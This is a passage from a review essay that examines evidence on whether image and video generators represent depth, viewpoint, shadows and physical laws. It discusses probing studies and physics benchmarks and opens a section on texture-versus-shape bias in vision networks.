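These edits mostly moved things across the canvas, so they reveal little about how the generator represents distance. In a smaller experiment that tested distance more directly, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth map, pasted it beside the original and increased the copy's depth. A second object appeared there and looked farther away as the depth increased. However, they also shrank the pasted shape to keep the perspective right, so the network did not have to work out that distant things look smaller. They tested only a few pictures and did not score the results. Overall, this is good evidence that the generator uses a rough record of which things are near and where they are, but not that it uses the rules of perspective.

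### Shadows, materials and hidden parts

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, probed for more properties, this time in real photographs. They marked two regions of a photograph, averaged the network's activity over each, and gave the difference between the two averages to a linear classifier that answered a yes-or-no question about the pair. Their score is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing scores 50.

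| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one object that something in front divides? | 84.8 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
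| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions and does not generate images. VQGAN generates images but had the lowest scores, so learning to generate images does not guarantee that a model represents the scene well.

The highest scores are less impressive than they look, because rough rules, such as that floor pixels are close, are enough to tell which of two regions is farther away. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of indoor photographs but tested estimates of the depth of every pixel. A probe on Stable Diffusion came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 83% of pixels. A probe on a smaller OpenCLIP network did so for only 52%, and its predictions seemed to rest on such rules, which are not enough to give the depth of a chair leg.

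The shadow question has a similar weakness. The wrong answers paired an object with another object's shadow. Since a shadow usually lies next to the object that casts it, a classifier could do well by using the distance between the two, without any information about the light.

People constantly join the visible parts of a half-hidden object, so the lower score on objects whose visible parts are separated matters when comparing the networks with human vision. In one case, the classifier failed to link two visible pieces of a sofa. Zhan and colleagues add that their classifiers were linear, so the networks may represent more about hidden parts and materials than these scores suggest.

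### One object from two sides

Photographs of a chair from the left and from the right show the same legs. El Banani and colleagues tested whether networks treat those legs as the same. Without using a probe, they matched each patch in one picture with the patch in the other that produced the most similar activity. They then checked how many of the 1,000 most distinctive matches paired patches showing the same physical point.

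With its best layer, Stable Diffusion got 91% of matches right on objects when the viewpoint changed by less than 30 degrees, 59% between 30 and 60 degrees, 26% between 60 and 90, and 11% between 90 and 120. DINOv2, which does not generate images, fell from 92% to 35% over the same range. On indoor scenes, Stable Diffusion was the most accurate of all the networks tested for changes under 15 degrees, at 66%, but got only 8% right beyond 60 degrees.

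The model made systematic mistakes when matching parts of chairs seen from very different angles. It matched legs with legs and seat corners with seat corners, but often the wrong ones. It seemed to identify each part by its type and its position in the picture, such as "chair leg, on the right". El Banani and colleagues suspect this is related to a known fault in systems that use image generators to build three-dimensional models. These systems sometimes produce an animal with a face on both sides of its head.

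El Banani and colleagues conclude that the networks encode the surface visible in one picture but not a single object that stays the same across pictures. This does not necessarily distinguish generators from people, since they also mention a theory of human shape perception in which people store a set of linked views and no viewpoint-free model. The test is also strict, because a network that represented a leg differently from each side would fail even if later layers could translate between the representations. An image generator draws one view at a time, so it has little need for features that are consistent across views. Such consistency does seem to be learnable. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way of training it into networks' features, after which matching errors stayed low even at extreme angles.

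### Reading the direction of the camera

A picture taken by a single camera has one viewing direction, which affects how everything in it appears. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) looked for a representation of this direction in eight networks, four of them image generators.

When a camera moves around two objects, they normally shift position in the image, so a probe could predict the viewing direction from their positions. Ding prevented this by rendering scenes of a red ball and a blue ball on a chequered floor, with the zoom and aim adjusted for every camera position so that the balls' centres fell on the same two pixels. Only the balls' apparent size, the shading, the shadows and the look of the floor changed with the viewing direction.

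Ding trained a small neural network, with no access to any of the eight models, on the visible geometry alone: the size and position of each ball's outline and the size, position and shape of its shadow. Ding trained both this decoder and the linear probes on views from cameras on six circular paths, then tested them on new scenes with cameras on four elliptical paths. Some test cameras were "within range" of the training cameras and others were "outside" it. If the balls were three metres apart, "within range" would mean less than 75 centimetres from a training camera, and "outside" would mean at least a metre and a half.

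| Source of the estimate | Error within range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α (generator) | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (generator) | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 (generator) | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (generator) | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| Measured outlines and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

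Within the range of camera positions used for training, the decoder of visible measurements did as well as the networks, because a few sizes and shadow positions are enough to fix the direction there and the decoder only has to interpolate. A probe's success on these pictures is therefore no evidence that a network represents anything beyond those measurements. Outside the range, the decoder's error rose to 63 degrees, compared with an average of 90 for random guessing, while the error for seven of the eight networks stayed between 6 and 8 degrees. These networks represent direction in a form that lets a simple weighted sum recover it at new camera positions. They don't just inherit this form from their input, since probes on the input were off by 73 degrees or more outside the range.

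Ding points out that the networks' training data may have included similar viewpoints, so perhaps only the probe was extrapolating. Four of the seven successful networks do not generate images, so whatever this record is, it does not come from generating images in particular.

In each network, the difference between the activity for the red ball and for the blue ball rotated within a plane as the camera moved, and the plane was the same for every scene. In PixArt-α, this plane accounted for 71% of the variation between views of new scenes. When either ball's activity was used alone, the figure was only 5%, so the plane captures the relation between the balls.

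### Where the viewing-direction result stops

The probe on PixArt-α still worked outside the range when the light varied (an error of 8 degrees) or the balls' colours varied (12 degrees). It did badly when the floor varied (40 degrees) and failed when cylinders replaced the balls (68 degrees).

Ding then used scans of real household objects under realistic lighting. No network had a single plane that worked for all of them. Each pair of objects had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variation on a new camera path, and probes fitted to one pair did not extrapolate. With one probe for all the pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still did well outside the fitted range, with an error of 14 degrees, but PixArt-α was off by 94 degrees and Stable Diffusion 3 by 108, both worse than guessing. Ding also cautions that any activity that varies smoothly with direction would trace something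 like a circle, and that image cues that change the same way in every scene could produce the shared plane. The networks may therefore not represent an abstract angle.

Edits to PixArt-α gave mixed results. Erasing the plane at the seventh of its 28 blocks raised the error of a probe on the next block from 7 to 37 degrees. Erasing another part of the activity with at least as much variation raised the error only to 9 degrees, although that erasure disturbed the network's output almost four times as much. Later blocks therefore get much of their information about direction through the plane.

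But setting the plane did not turn the camera. Ding ran the generator backwards from 16 rendered pictures to find noise that would produce them, and kept the eight it could then reproduce faithfully. He regenerated these while holding the plane at a direction 90 or 180 degrees away. The balls' material, the shadows and the floor's texture changed, but the viewpoint moved by at most 7 degrees. He also adjusted the unfinished picture itself to bring the probe's reading to the new direction. The reading came within 10 degrees of the target, but the main change in the picture was the colour of the balls.

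This resembles Rayworld, where an edit changed the probe's reading but did not move the disc. It seems fairly clear that this happened here because the probe and the first kind of edit covered only the balls, while the floor and background, which carry most of the perspective, kept the old viewpoint. In the second experiment, the balls took up 5% of the picture but received 42% of the adjustment, because repainting them was the easiest way to change the probe's reading. PixArt-α may also record the viewpoint across the rest of the picture. Ding's edits show only that the record at the balls does not control the scene.

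### Errors that give generated pictures away

If image generators fully represented perspective and light, it should be hard to tell their pictures from photographs by geometry alone. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tried to do so in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, using three classifiers that never received the pixels. One used only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third an estimate of how each point lies relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

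The generated pictures were made from captions of real photographs of rooms and streets, mainly with Kandinsky 3. An ordinary classifier with access to the pixels then filtered out the easy cases. On the remaining indoor pictures, this classifier scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the line classifier scored 0.82. The perspective classifier scored 0.84 on the remaining outdoor pictures. The classifiers also detected pictures from PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, none of which they had trained on, but failed on pictures from DeepFloyd.

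A classifier can detect a difference that isn't an error. If Kandinsky tended to draw rooms straight on, for example, the lines in its images would differ from those in photographs without breaking any rule. Sarkar and colleagues address this with heat maps of the areas that most influenced the classifiers, and some of these mark real mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different lamps. But they chose these examples, and they don't report how many pictures contain a true error.

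They suspect that fixing the fault requires "structural innovation in the generator", not just more data, because accurate shadows depend on precise coordination over long distances in the picture. If they are right, the fault would be a difference in kind. This is a guess, since they did not compare versions of one generator trained on different amounts of data.

### The sun and the length of a shadow

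Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, used a setting in which the geometry could be checked exactly. Their pictures, 32 pixels wide, showed a sun, an upright pole and the pole's shadow. A coarse rule says that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole. A fine rule says that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on one straight line, so that

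l₁ × h₂ = l₂ × h₁

where l₁ is the horizontal distance from sun to pole, h₁ the height of the sun above the pole's top, h₂ the height of the pole and l₂ the length of the shadow. If the sun is 10 pixels to the left of a 6-pixel pole and 5 pixels above its top, the shadow should extend 10 × 6 / 5 = 12 pixels to the right.

A diffusion model trained on 4,000 such pictures generated 2,000 more. About 30% of these lacked one of the three elements. Of the rest, only one broke the coarse rule. The fine rule held only loosely. The fit between the two sides of the equation had an r² of 0.85, compared with nearly 1 for the training pictures, and just ten pictures satisfied the rule to within 1%. The 1% criterion is harsh, since a one-pixel error on a 12-pixel shadow is an error of 8%. Larger training sets of up to 40,000 pictures, higher resolution and transformer designs did not change the overall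 pattern. A separate classifier that steered the generation towards pictures obeying the fine rule raised the r² only to 0.90.

Han and colleagues blame the training objective. They prove that, for pictures in which the strengths of two patches always add up to one, a certain network will always break this rule by a fixed amount. But that network predicts each patch from that patch alone and cannot use one to correct the other, so the proof shows a limit of local prediction. Their own formula for the best possible prediction obeys the rule exactly, so squared error does not prevent a network that can combine the patches from obeying it.

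A simpler explanation is that squared error barely penalises small mistakes. Suppose the 12-pixel shadow is one pixel thick. Drawing it on the wrong side of the pole gets 24 pixels wrong, 12 where the shadow should be and 12 where it should not. Drawing it one pixel too long gets only one wrong, out of 1,024 in the picture. The pressure to learn the coarse rule is therefore much stronger, and a network might learn the fine rule only after much more training, or stop improving first.

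Han and colleagues had only examples for large generators, in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 drew building shadows in the wrong direction and mirror reflections that did not match the toys in front of the mirror.

### Generators of 2026

More recent systems do better, but the question isn't settled. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) tests spatial descriptions, whose meaning can depend on the viewpoint they assume. For example, "to the left of the chair" may mean left in the picture or to the chair's own left. GPT-Image-1 scored 33.3% on the measure for the camera's frame and 17.0% on the frame-of-reference measure. Its successor, GPT-Image-2, roughly doubled both scores, to 68.2% and 38.2%, but the gap between them widened from about 16 to 30 points. Gemini 3 Pro Image had a gap of nearly 18 points. These gaps fit the evidence that networks represent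 a scene largely as it looks from one place. Part of the gap could also come from errors in interpreting the description rather than in representing geometry.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects prompts at the limit of what generators can do, covering nine abilities that include strict physical consistency. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100. Programming models such as GPT-6 Astra followed the prompts more closely, though their pictures were less attractive. Presumably they draw by writing code, in which case they can calculate where a shadow falls, as EQUATION would. The score covers all nine abilities and the prompts are deliberately the hardest available, so it is better evidence of how much generators could improve than of how well they represent geometry.

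Image generators can still handle light better than other systems. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) proposes using an image editor to supply knowledge about shadows that vision-language models lack.

### Knowing the geometry and drawing it wrongly

Both groups of studies include PixArt-α, and their findings about it can both be true. A probe can estimate the camera's direction from the model's internal activity to within a few degrees, and classifiers can use geometry to tell its pictures from real ones.

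Most of the probes tested how networks process existing pictures, rather than how they generate new ones. Ding, Zhan and El Banani gave the networks finished pictures with some noise added. A camera or a renderer had already made the geometry of those pictures consistent, so the networks only had to detect it. A generator that starts from pure noise has to create a consistent scene itself. Of these studies, only Chen and colleagues probed the network while it was generating an image, and they found a rough layout.

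A generator can also represent a variable too imprecisely to draw the scene correctly. Suppose it represents the sun's height above the horizon with an error of 6 degrees. When the sun is at 20 degrees, a two-metre pole casts a 5.5-metre shadow, but a generator that put the sun at 26 degrees would draw a 4.1-metre one. The shadow would fall on the correct side but be a quarter too short. Han and colleagues found this pattern, and it would not mean that the generator lacked a variable for the sun's height.

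An image generator can represent depth well and still get perspective wrong. The depth probes read each part of the picture separately, and a room can have every wall at about the right distance while its parallel edges fail to meet at one vanishing point. The order of generation may add to the problem. The layout is settled in the first few steps of generation, and later predictions rely more on nearby pixels, so a shadow's exact edge could form when the lamp casting it has little influence on it.

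Many people who see depth perfectly well cannot draw a room in perspective, but they are an imperfect comparison for Stable Diffusion. People learn to see and to draw separately, and drawing also takes a trained hand, whereas Stable Diffusion learned everything it has by learning to draw. If it does represent geometry accurately but fails to show it in its images, the most likely explanation is that training penalizes small errors only slightly.

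A less generous reading is that the network has no single representation of the scene. It may have separate representations of depth and of the relation between two balls, along with a tendency to put shadows opposite bright areas. These would usually agree because they usually agreed in the training photographs. Ding's edits failed to turn the camera, which fits this reading but doesn't prove it. This alone would not make generators different in kind from people, who may not use one light direction for every task either.

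Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by collecting pictures in which a generator drew a shadow wrongly and reading the lamp's position from the network's activity while it drew them. If the reading was right and the shadow wrong, the generator represented the geometry but failed to use it. If the reading matched the wrong shadow, the representation was wrong. If different parts of the network gave different positions for the lamp, the generator probably had no single representation of the scene.

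## Whether video generators represent physical laws

The diffusion model that drew suns and poles learned which side of the pole the shadow belongs on, but only roughly how long the shadow should be. Similarly, almost every dropped object in a video falls, so a video generator can learn that things fall without learning that they gain speed at a constant rate. A physical law is a relation that holds for all values of its variables, including values nobody has observed. Unlike LOOK-UP, EQUATION contains such a relation.

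### Balls outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, built a two-dimensional simulator and trained diffusion models from scratch on its videos, so they knew exactly what each model had received. In some videos a ball moves at constant speed, and in others a ball flies sideways and falls. In the rest, two balls meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. All the balls have the same density, so their sizes determine their masses, and the speed of ball 1 after a collision is

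v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂) × v₁ + 2 × m₂ × v₂] / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and v₁ and v₂ the speeds beforehand, with motion to the left counted as negative. If a ball of mass 1 moving right at 3 meets a ball of mass 4 moving left at 1, it bounces back at (−9 − 8) / 5 = −3.4. The formula works equally well for a ball moving at 300.

Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program then measured the balls' speeds and compared them with the simulator's. For motion at constant speed, a model with 310 million weights trained on 3 million videos had an average error of 0.012 on sizes and speeds within the training range. The measuring program alone had an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427. Training on more videos did not reliably reduce the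 error outside the range. A smaller model had errors there of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. Larger models did no better.

The mistakes seemed to come from imitating the training videos. In one experiment, those videos contained only slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). Given a ball at a speed in between, the models tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training videos. In another, the training balls moved at 2.5 to 4, in both directions. A slower ball moving right sometimes turned around after the third frame, although no training ball did. Kang and colleagues think the model was imitating the most similar training videos, some of which showed a ball moving left. LOOK-UP would behave like this if it answered every new question from the nearest row of its table.

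Another experiment examined which similarities to the training data most influence a model's output. After training on blue squares and red balls, a model given a blue ball turned it into a square, and this kind of change happened in all 1,400 tests. Pairwise comparisons ranked the properties, from most to least influential, as colour, size, speed and shape.

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used a simulator with eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars, and put four kinds in each scene, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten for testing. People judged 67% of a model's test videos physically implausible when it had trained on six of the other combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

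Neither more data nor a larger model removed the errors outside the training range, which looks like a difference in kind. But all the extra videos came from the same range of speeds, so they could not distinguish a law that holds at every speed from a rule that holds only up to the fastest ball. Videos from a wider range would probably have helped, because the models filled in missing speeds correctly when the gap in the training data was small. Ordinary footage covers most everyday speeds, so a generator trained on it could be accurate for most scenes without representing a law. Kang and colleagues say that people who have learned a law can easily extrapolate, but they tested no people.

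### Benchmarks of current generators

Commercial generators are much larger than these models and train on far more varied footage. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems depend on familiar scenes. It uses 80 tasks that need a tool. Each task is paired with the normal tool, two unusual ones that would work, such as a hardcover book for hammering a nail, and two that would not, such as a sponge for cutting a carrot.

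An AI judge checked whether the right objects appeared with the right properties. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 66% on this check with normal tools, 44% with unusual ones and 39% with impossible ones. Its physical realism score, on a scale of 0 to 5, fell from 3.1 to 2.3 and then 2.2. Human raters gave higher scores but found the same decline. Google's Veo 3.1 showed a similar decline.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise templates of interactions. The decline shows that the models depend on familiar scenes, but not all of it concerns physics, since Sora 2's picture quality also fell, from 3.4 to 2.7 and 2.5. Stating the correct outcome in the prompt barely changed Sora 2's scores with unusual tools, which suggests that predicting the outcome was not the main difficulty.

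A generator may also get the physics right only because of its prompt. The survey *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* notes that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt mentioned falling. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They gave 11 generators a starting picture and an instruction, then had AI systems answer questions about each video and mark the answers. When the prompt also described what should happen, Sora 2's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 45.4%, and the models with publicly available weights gained between 9.9 and 14.8 percentage points.

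The main score in this test combines the share of correct answers with accuracy on questions about the order and causes of events:

score = (all answers)^0.8 × (answers about order and cause)^0.2

A generator that got 50% overall and 30% on order and cause would score about 45 out of 100. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest, at 39.8, and the open models scored between 14.4 and 17.9. Veo 3.1-Fast reached 55.0 on world knowledge, which includes physics. The overall scores also cover logic puzzles and diagram reading, so they are a poor measure of physics alone.

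*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured physical quantities directly and tested newer generators. The researchers set 40 tasks, each with a starting picture and a prompt, and made four videos of each with eight generators. Programs tracked the objects and checked a relation that the physics requires, such as distance growing with the square of time in free fall. Such relations hold at any picture scale or frame rate.

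The score for a video was

score = 0.15 × consistency + 0.85 × physics

where consistency is an AI judge's rating of whether the right objects and events are visible throughout. Physics counted as zero if consistency was below 80. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the generators:

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos 3 Super | CogVideoX-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water finds its level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 94.1 |
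| Light reflects off a mirror | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| A ball falls freely | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Two equal balls collide | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 | 18.8 |

In one of the two ice tasks, plain ice melts and the water level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. In the other, the ice holds a stone, and the level falls. For example, 100 grams of ice holding a 10-gram stone with a volume of 4 cubic centimetres displaces 110 cubic centimetres of water while it floats. After the ice melts, the meltwater takes up 100 cubic centimetres and the sunken stone 4. All eight generators scored zero for physics on the stone task. A generator that always kept the water level constant would be right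 about plain ice and wrong about the stone. Seedance's scores fit this pattern, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell why it failed.

Video generators also fail at free fall, a more basic test. Their videos were almost perfectly consistent, but the average score was only 26.6. *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported an average physics score of 13.88 and showed examples from Seedance 2.5 and Wan 2.2 in which the ball fell at nearly constant speed. The eight generators' scores ranged only from 18 to 35, so the systems that did best overall had little advantage on free fall.

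Faulty measurement is an unlikely explanation, since the measuring programs averaged 97.5 on 480 simple animations computed from the correct formulas. People are less reliable judges. When Gao and colleagues had two human raters compare pairs of generated videos, the raters agreed only 57% of the time on which video was more physically correct or whether the two were equal. Many of these errors are evidently hard to see, so a generator's videos can look convincing without obeying the law.

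### Running the generator backwards

A generator's internal activity might still contain physical information that its videos lack. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in three open video generators, using real and simulated clips known to be physically possible or impossible. To get the activity a generator would have had if it had produced those clips itself, they ran the generation process in reverse.

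These generators compress a video into a code and remove noise from the code. At each step the network estimates a velocity v, the direction and rate at which the noisy code Z should change, and the procedure applies it:

next Z = Z + h × v(Z)

where h is the size of the step. Going back exactly would require the velocity at the earlier point, which is unknown. Esmati and colleagues used the velocity at the later point instead. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that v always equals Z. A forward step of 0.01 takes 1 to 1.01. The backward step subtracts 0.01 × 1.01 and arrives at 0.9999, which is off by 0.0001. With a step five times as large, the error is 25 times as large.

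Researchers converted each clip back to noise in 100 steps, recorded the generators' activity along the way, and fitted linear probes to distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones. At the halfway step, probes on the smallest generator, WAN-1.3B, were right 81.27% of the time on average. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a network that learned by predicting summaries of video, as LeCun recommends, averaged 71.36%. Probes on the compressed code alone were right 50% of the time, which is chance.

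The transformer must get its information from the code, so the code contains information about plausibility despite the chance result, but a weighted sum cannot extract it there. The generator's processing put that information into a form that a weighted sum can extract, although nobody had trained the generator to judge physics. Esmati and colleagues also used simulated videos of falling balls from Kang and colleagues, and recovered each ball's starting position and speed almost perfectly, though the speed estimates from WAN-1.3B were somewhat less accurate.

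The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less convincing. The averages cover every layer, and V-JEPA 2's score is lowered by its early layers, which other researchers have found perform near chance on this sort of task. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) cites a different comparison in which V-JEPA did best.

It's also uncertain how much physics the task requires. In IntPhys, one of the two test sets, the impossible clips show objects that vanish, change shape or jump to another path. A network may only need to detect a sudden break in an otherwise smooth clip. This ability is useful, and infants seem to have it too, but it does not involve gravity or momentum.

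With 20 backward steps instead of 100, Esmati and colleagues could still rebuild the clip with little loss of quality, but their probes' accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They take this to mean that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video. A simpler explanation is that using fewer steps caused larger errors, which produced noisy codes unlike those the network was trained on. The exact path does not seem necessary in general, since Kneifl and colleagues could still read physical quantities after adding random noise to the code instead.

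### What adding noise to a layer tests

To find out which parts of a network affect plausibility, Esmati and colleagues disturbed one block of layers at a time while the generator made a video:

disturbed activity = activity + α × (typical spread of the activity) × random noise

α sets the strength of the disturbance. They then ran the finished video backwards and used their probes to score how implausible it had become. In WAN-1.3B, disturbing the early blocks, especially the fourth to sixth, made the video most implausible. In LTX-2B, both early and late blocks mattered. The probes, however, worked best on later blocks, around the 22nd of 30 in WAN-1.3B.

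So the blocks where plausibility is easiest to read are not the ones that matter most for producing it. But random noise damages everything a block does. If noise in an early block makes a ball flicker, the video becomes less plausible even if that block has nothing to do with physics. The researchers also used their own probe to judge plausibility, so any bias in the probe carries over to the result. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational, with only partial causal evidence.

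### Speed and gravity inside a generator

Kneifl and colleagues tested for particular physical quantities rather than plausibility. They rendered 200 simulated videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a thrown ball, added noise, and ran them through three larger generators, including the 14-billion-weight Wan 2.1. Linear probes on the networks' activity recovered speed, direction, total momentum and the strength of gravity. For comparison, they also trained probes on the networks' input, which includes the clean first frame that the generators receive. For gravity, the fit (r²) was 0.40 to 0.69 higher for the activity probes than for the input probes, even when the input had little noise.

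A single frame doesn't show gravity, so the network has to combine several frames to find it. If a ball has fallen 5, 20 and 45 centimetres after equal intervals, it moved 5, 15 and 25 centimetres in successive intervals, and the constant increase of 10 gives the acceleration. Yet Kneifl and colleagues could read gravity from the activity for one compressed frame. Their probes worked best on the 1–2% of patches on and around the ball, and much worse on equally large regions elsewhere. This is quite like a record attached to an object, which critics of generators say is missing. The probes also partly transferred to new backgrounds and object shapes.

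A probe on the frames before a collision could read a ball's speed after it, with 51% to 80% of the usual fit. The networks may not be predicting that speed, because they process all the frames together, including noisy versions of the later ones.

They also intervened on the direction of rolling. When they added the probe's direction to the activity during generation, the ball rolled the other way. This is much better evidence than the noise experiment, because the change was specific and visible in the video. It shows that at least one motion variable can be edited. However, the direction of rolling is a variable, not a physical law. The corresponding test for gravity would be to set it to the Moon's value and check whether the ball falls more slowly in the right proportion throughout the clip, as it would in EQUATION.

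### Video encoders and the physics engine

Physics engines also have variables for speed and direction, but they reuse them for every calculation. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks do something similar. They studied video encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of clips. These encoders turn video into internal activity but do not generate video, and the researchers note that diffusion models might be organised differently.

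Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 could not distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones, with accuracy near 50%. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers, and fell towards the end. Probes could read the direction of a moving ball from about the same depth, and its speed from much earlier layers.

Joseph and colleagues reasoned that if the network worked like a physics engine, its judgements of plausibility should use its representation of motion direction. They compared the subspaces of the network's activity that the plausibility and direction probes relied on. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated subspaces are nearly 90 degrees apart, and identical ones are at 0. The angles between these two averaged 69 to 83 degrees, and 7% to 13% of the plausibility subspace overlapped with the direction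 subspace, which is no more than chance would give.

The encoders also represented the direction of motion across many dimensions. Changing the activity along one probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing it along dozens of probe directions at once reduced the error to less than half a degree. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders have separate, distributed representations for different tasks, closer to rules of thumb than to a physics engine.

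The separation between direction and plausibility is weaker evidence against a compact physics engine than it seems, because an engine could compute plausibility from direction and store the result elsewhere. A video game, for example, uses a car's velocity to work out whether it has crashed, but stores the two separately. Many of the impossible clips, such as those in which an object vanishes, can also be recognised without knowing the direction of motion. The wide spread of direction across units is better evidence, although an engine could in principle spread its variables in the same way.

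Other results suggest that the two abilities share some processing. When the researchers prevented certain layers from combining nearby patches and frames, both direction and plausibility became much harder to read, but object recognition in photographs barely changed.

The depth at which physics becomes readable varies between networks. It was most readable about three-quarters of the way through WAN-1.3B, but Kneifl and colleagues could read most of their quantities from the first few blocks of larger generators. Some of this variation probably comes from the tasks, since telling possible from impossible clips is different from measuring speed. In Alam (2026), *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, probes on a small VideoMAE were about 70% accurate from the first layer to the sixth, with no sharp rise.

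Alam also changed this encoder's activity along its plausibility probe's direction, and the probe's output changed as intended. Such an edit is almost certain to change the probe's output, and because an encoder does not make videos, nothing independent of the probe could confirm that the network now treated the clip as impossible.

### Laws, learned regularities or unused knowledge

The evidence that video generators represent physical laws is weak. Some generators slow a ball down because their training videos contained slower balls, which a network applying the law of inertia would not do. Some let balls fall at a steady speed, which is inconsistent with constant acceleration. The ability to estimate gravity from a clip is not strong evidence either, because a system can measure how fast a ball accelerates in a finished video without representing any law of motion or being able to make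 a new ball accelerate correctly.

Learned regularities explain more of the results, including the good performance within the training range, the imitation of similar cases outside it, and the drop in quality with unusual tools. They are also compatible with everything the probes found, since a network might need to track an object's speed and direction to apply a regularity such as "things moving this fast usually end up there". So the network can represent quantities such as speed and direction without representing the law that relates them. The same may be true of people, since psychologists still dispute whether human judgements about motion come from anything like a physics engine.

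The idea that generators represent more physics than their videos show rests mainly on probes succeeding on models that produce physically wrong videos. But the probes of Esmati and colleagues and Kneifl and colleagues, like most probes for depth and viewpoint, mostly read a model's activity as it processes existing clips, which already contain the motion. Their success doesn't mean that a generator starting from pure noise represents the correct motion but fails to render it.

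Some evidence comes from generation itself. Kneifl and colleagues cite work that uses probes during generation to discard videos heading for implausible results. If the generator's activity shows that a video is going wrong and the generator continues anyway, it has information it does not use. However, the signal may only show that the unfinished video already contains a mistake. Kneifl and colleagues also cite a study that traces some failures to attention that locks in motion early, which would explain why later information fails to correct the motion.

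*One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026) examines the question in Cosmos3-Super, which generates both text and video. It compares the event measured in each video with the system's written prediction and with the correct physics. If the written prediction were correct and the video wrong, that would be clear evidence that the system had knowledge its video did not use. It would be weaker evidence that the part that makes the video had this knowledge, because text and video use mostly separate networks of about 31 billion weights each. Davis's leaking coffee cup is a similar case.

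Each of these readings can be right about a different quantity in the same generator. Wan 2.1 appears to use its record of which way a ball is rolling, since changing that record changed the video. It might not use its record of gravity during generation, which would explain its failure in free fall. If the record of gravity does affect the video, but only through typical paths from the training footage, then the failure would come from relying on regularities in that footage instead of a physical law.

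## Whether models and people rely on the same visual evidence

When a video generator makes a ball fall at constant speed, the mistake is easy to interpret. Correct answers are harder to interpret because two systems can reach the same answer from different evidence. A person and a network might both label a photograph "cat", the person because of the animal's outline and the network because of its fur. Their labels would differ only for something like a hairless cat, which has the outline but not the fur.

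Most experiments on this question tested networks built to recognise objects. Generators are trained on a different task, so those results may not apply to them. Only two of the studies below tested generators, one on object recognition and one on illusions of brightness and colour.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated outline from surface by making cue-conflict images, in which the two belong to different objects. For example, a program repainted a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin but kept the cat's shape. They showed 1,280 such images to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs), which had to choose among 16 kinds of object. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited any further processing. Their score was

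shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

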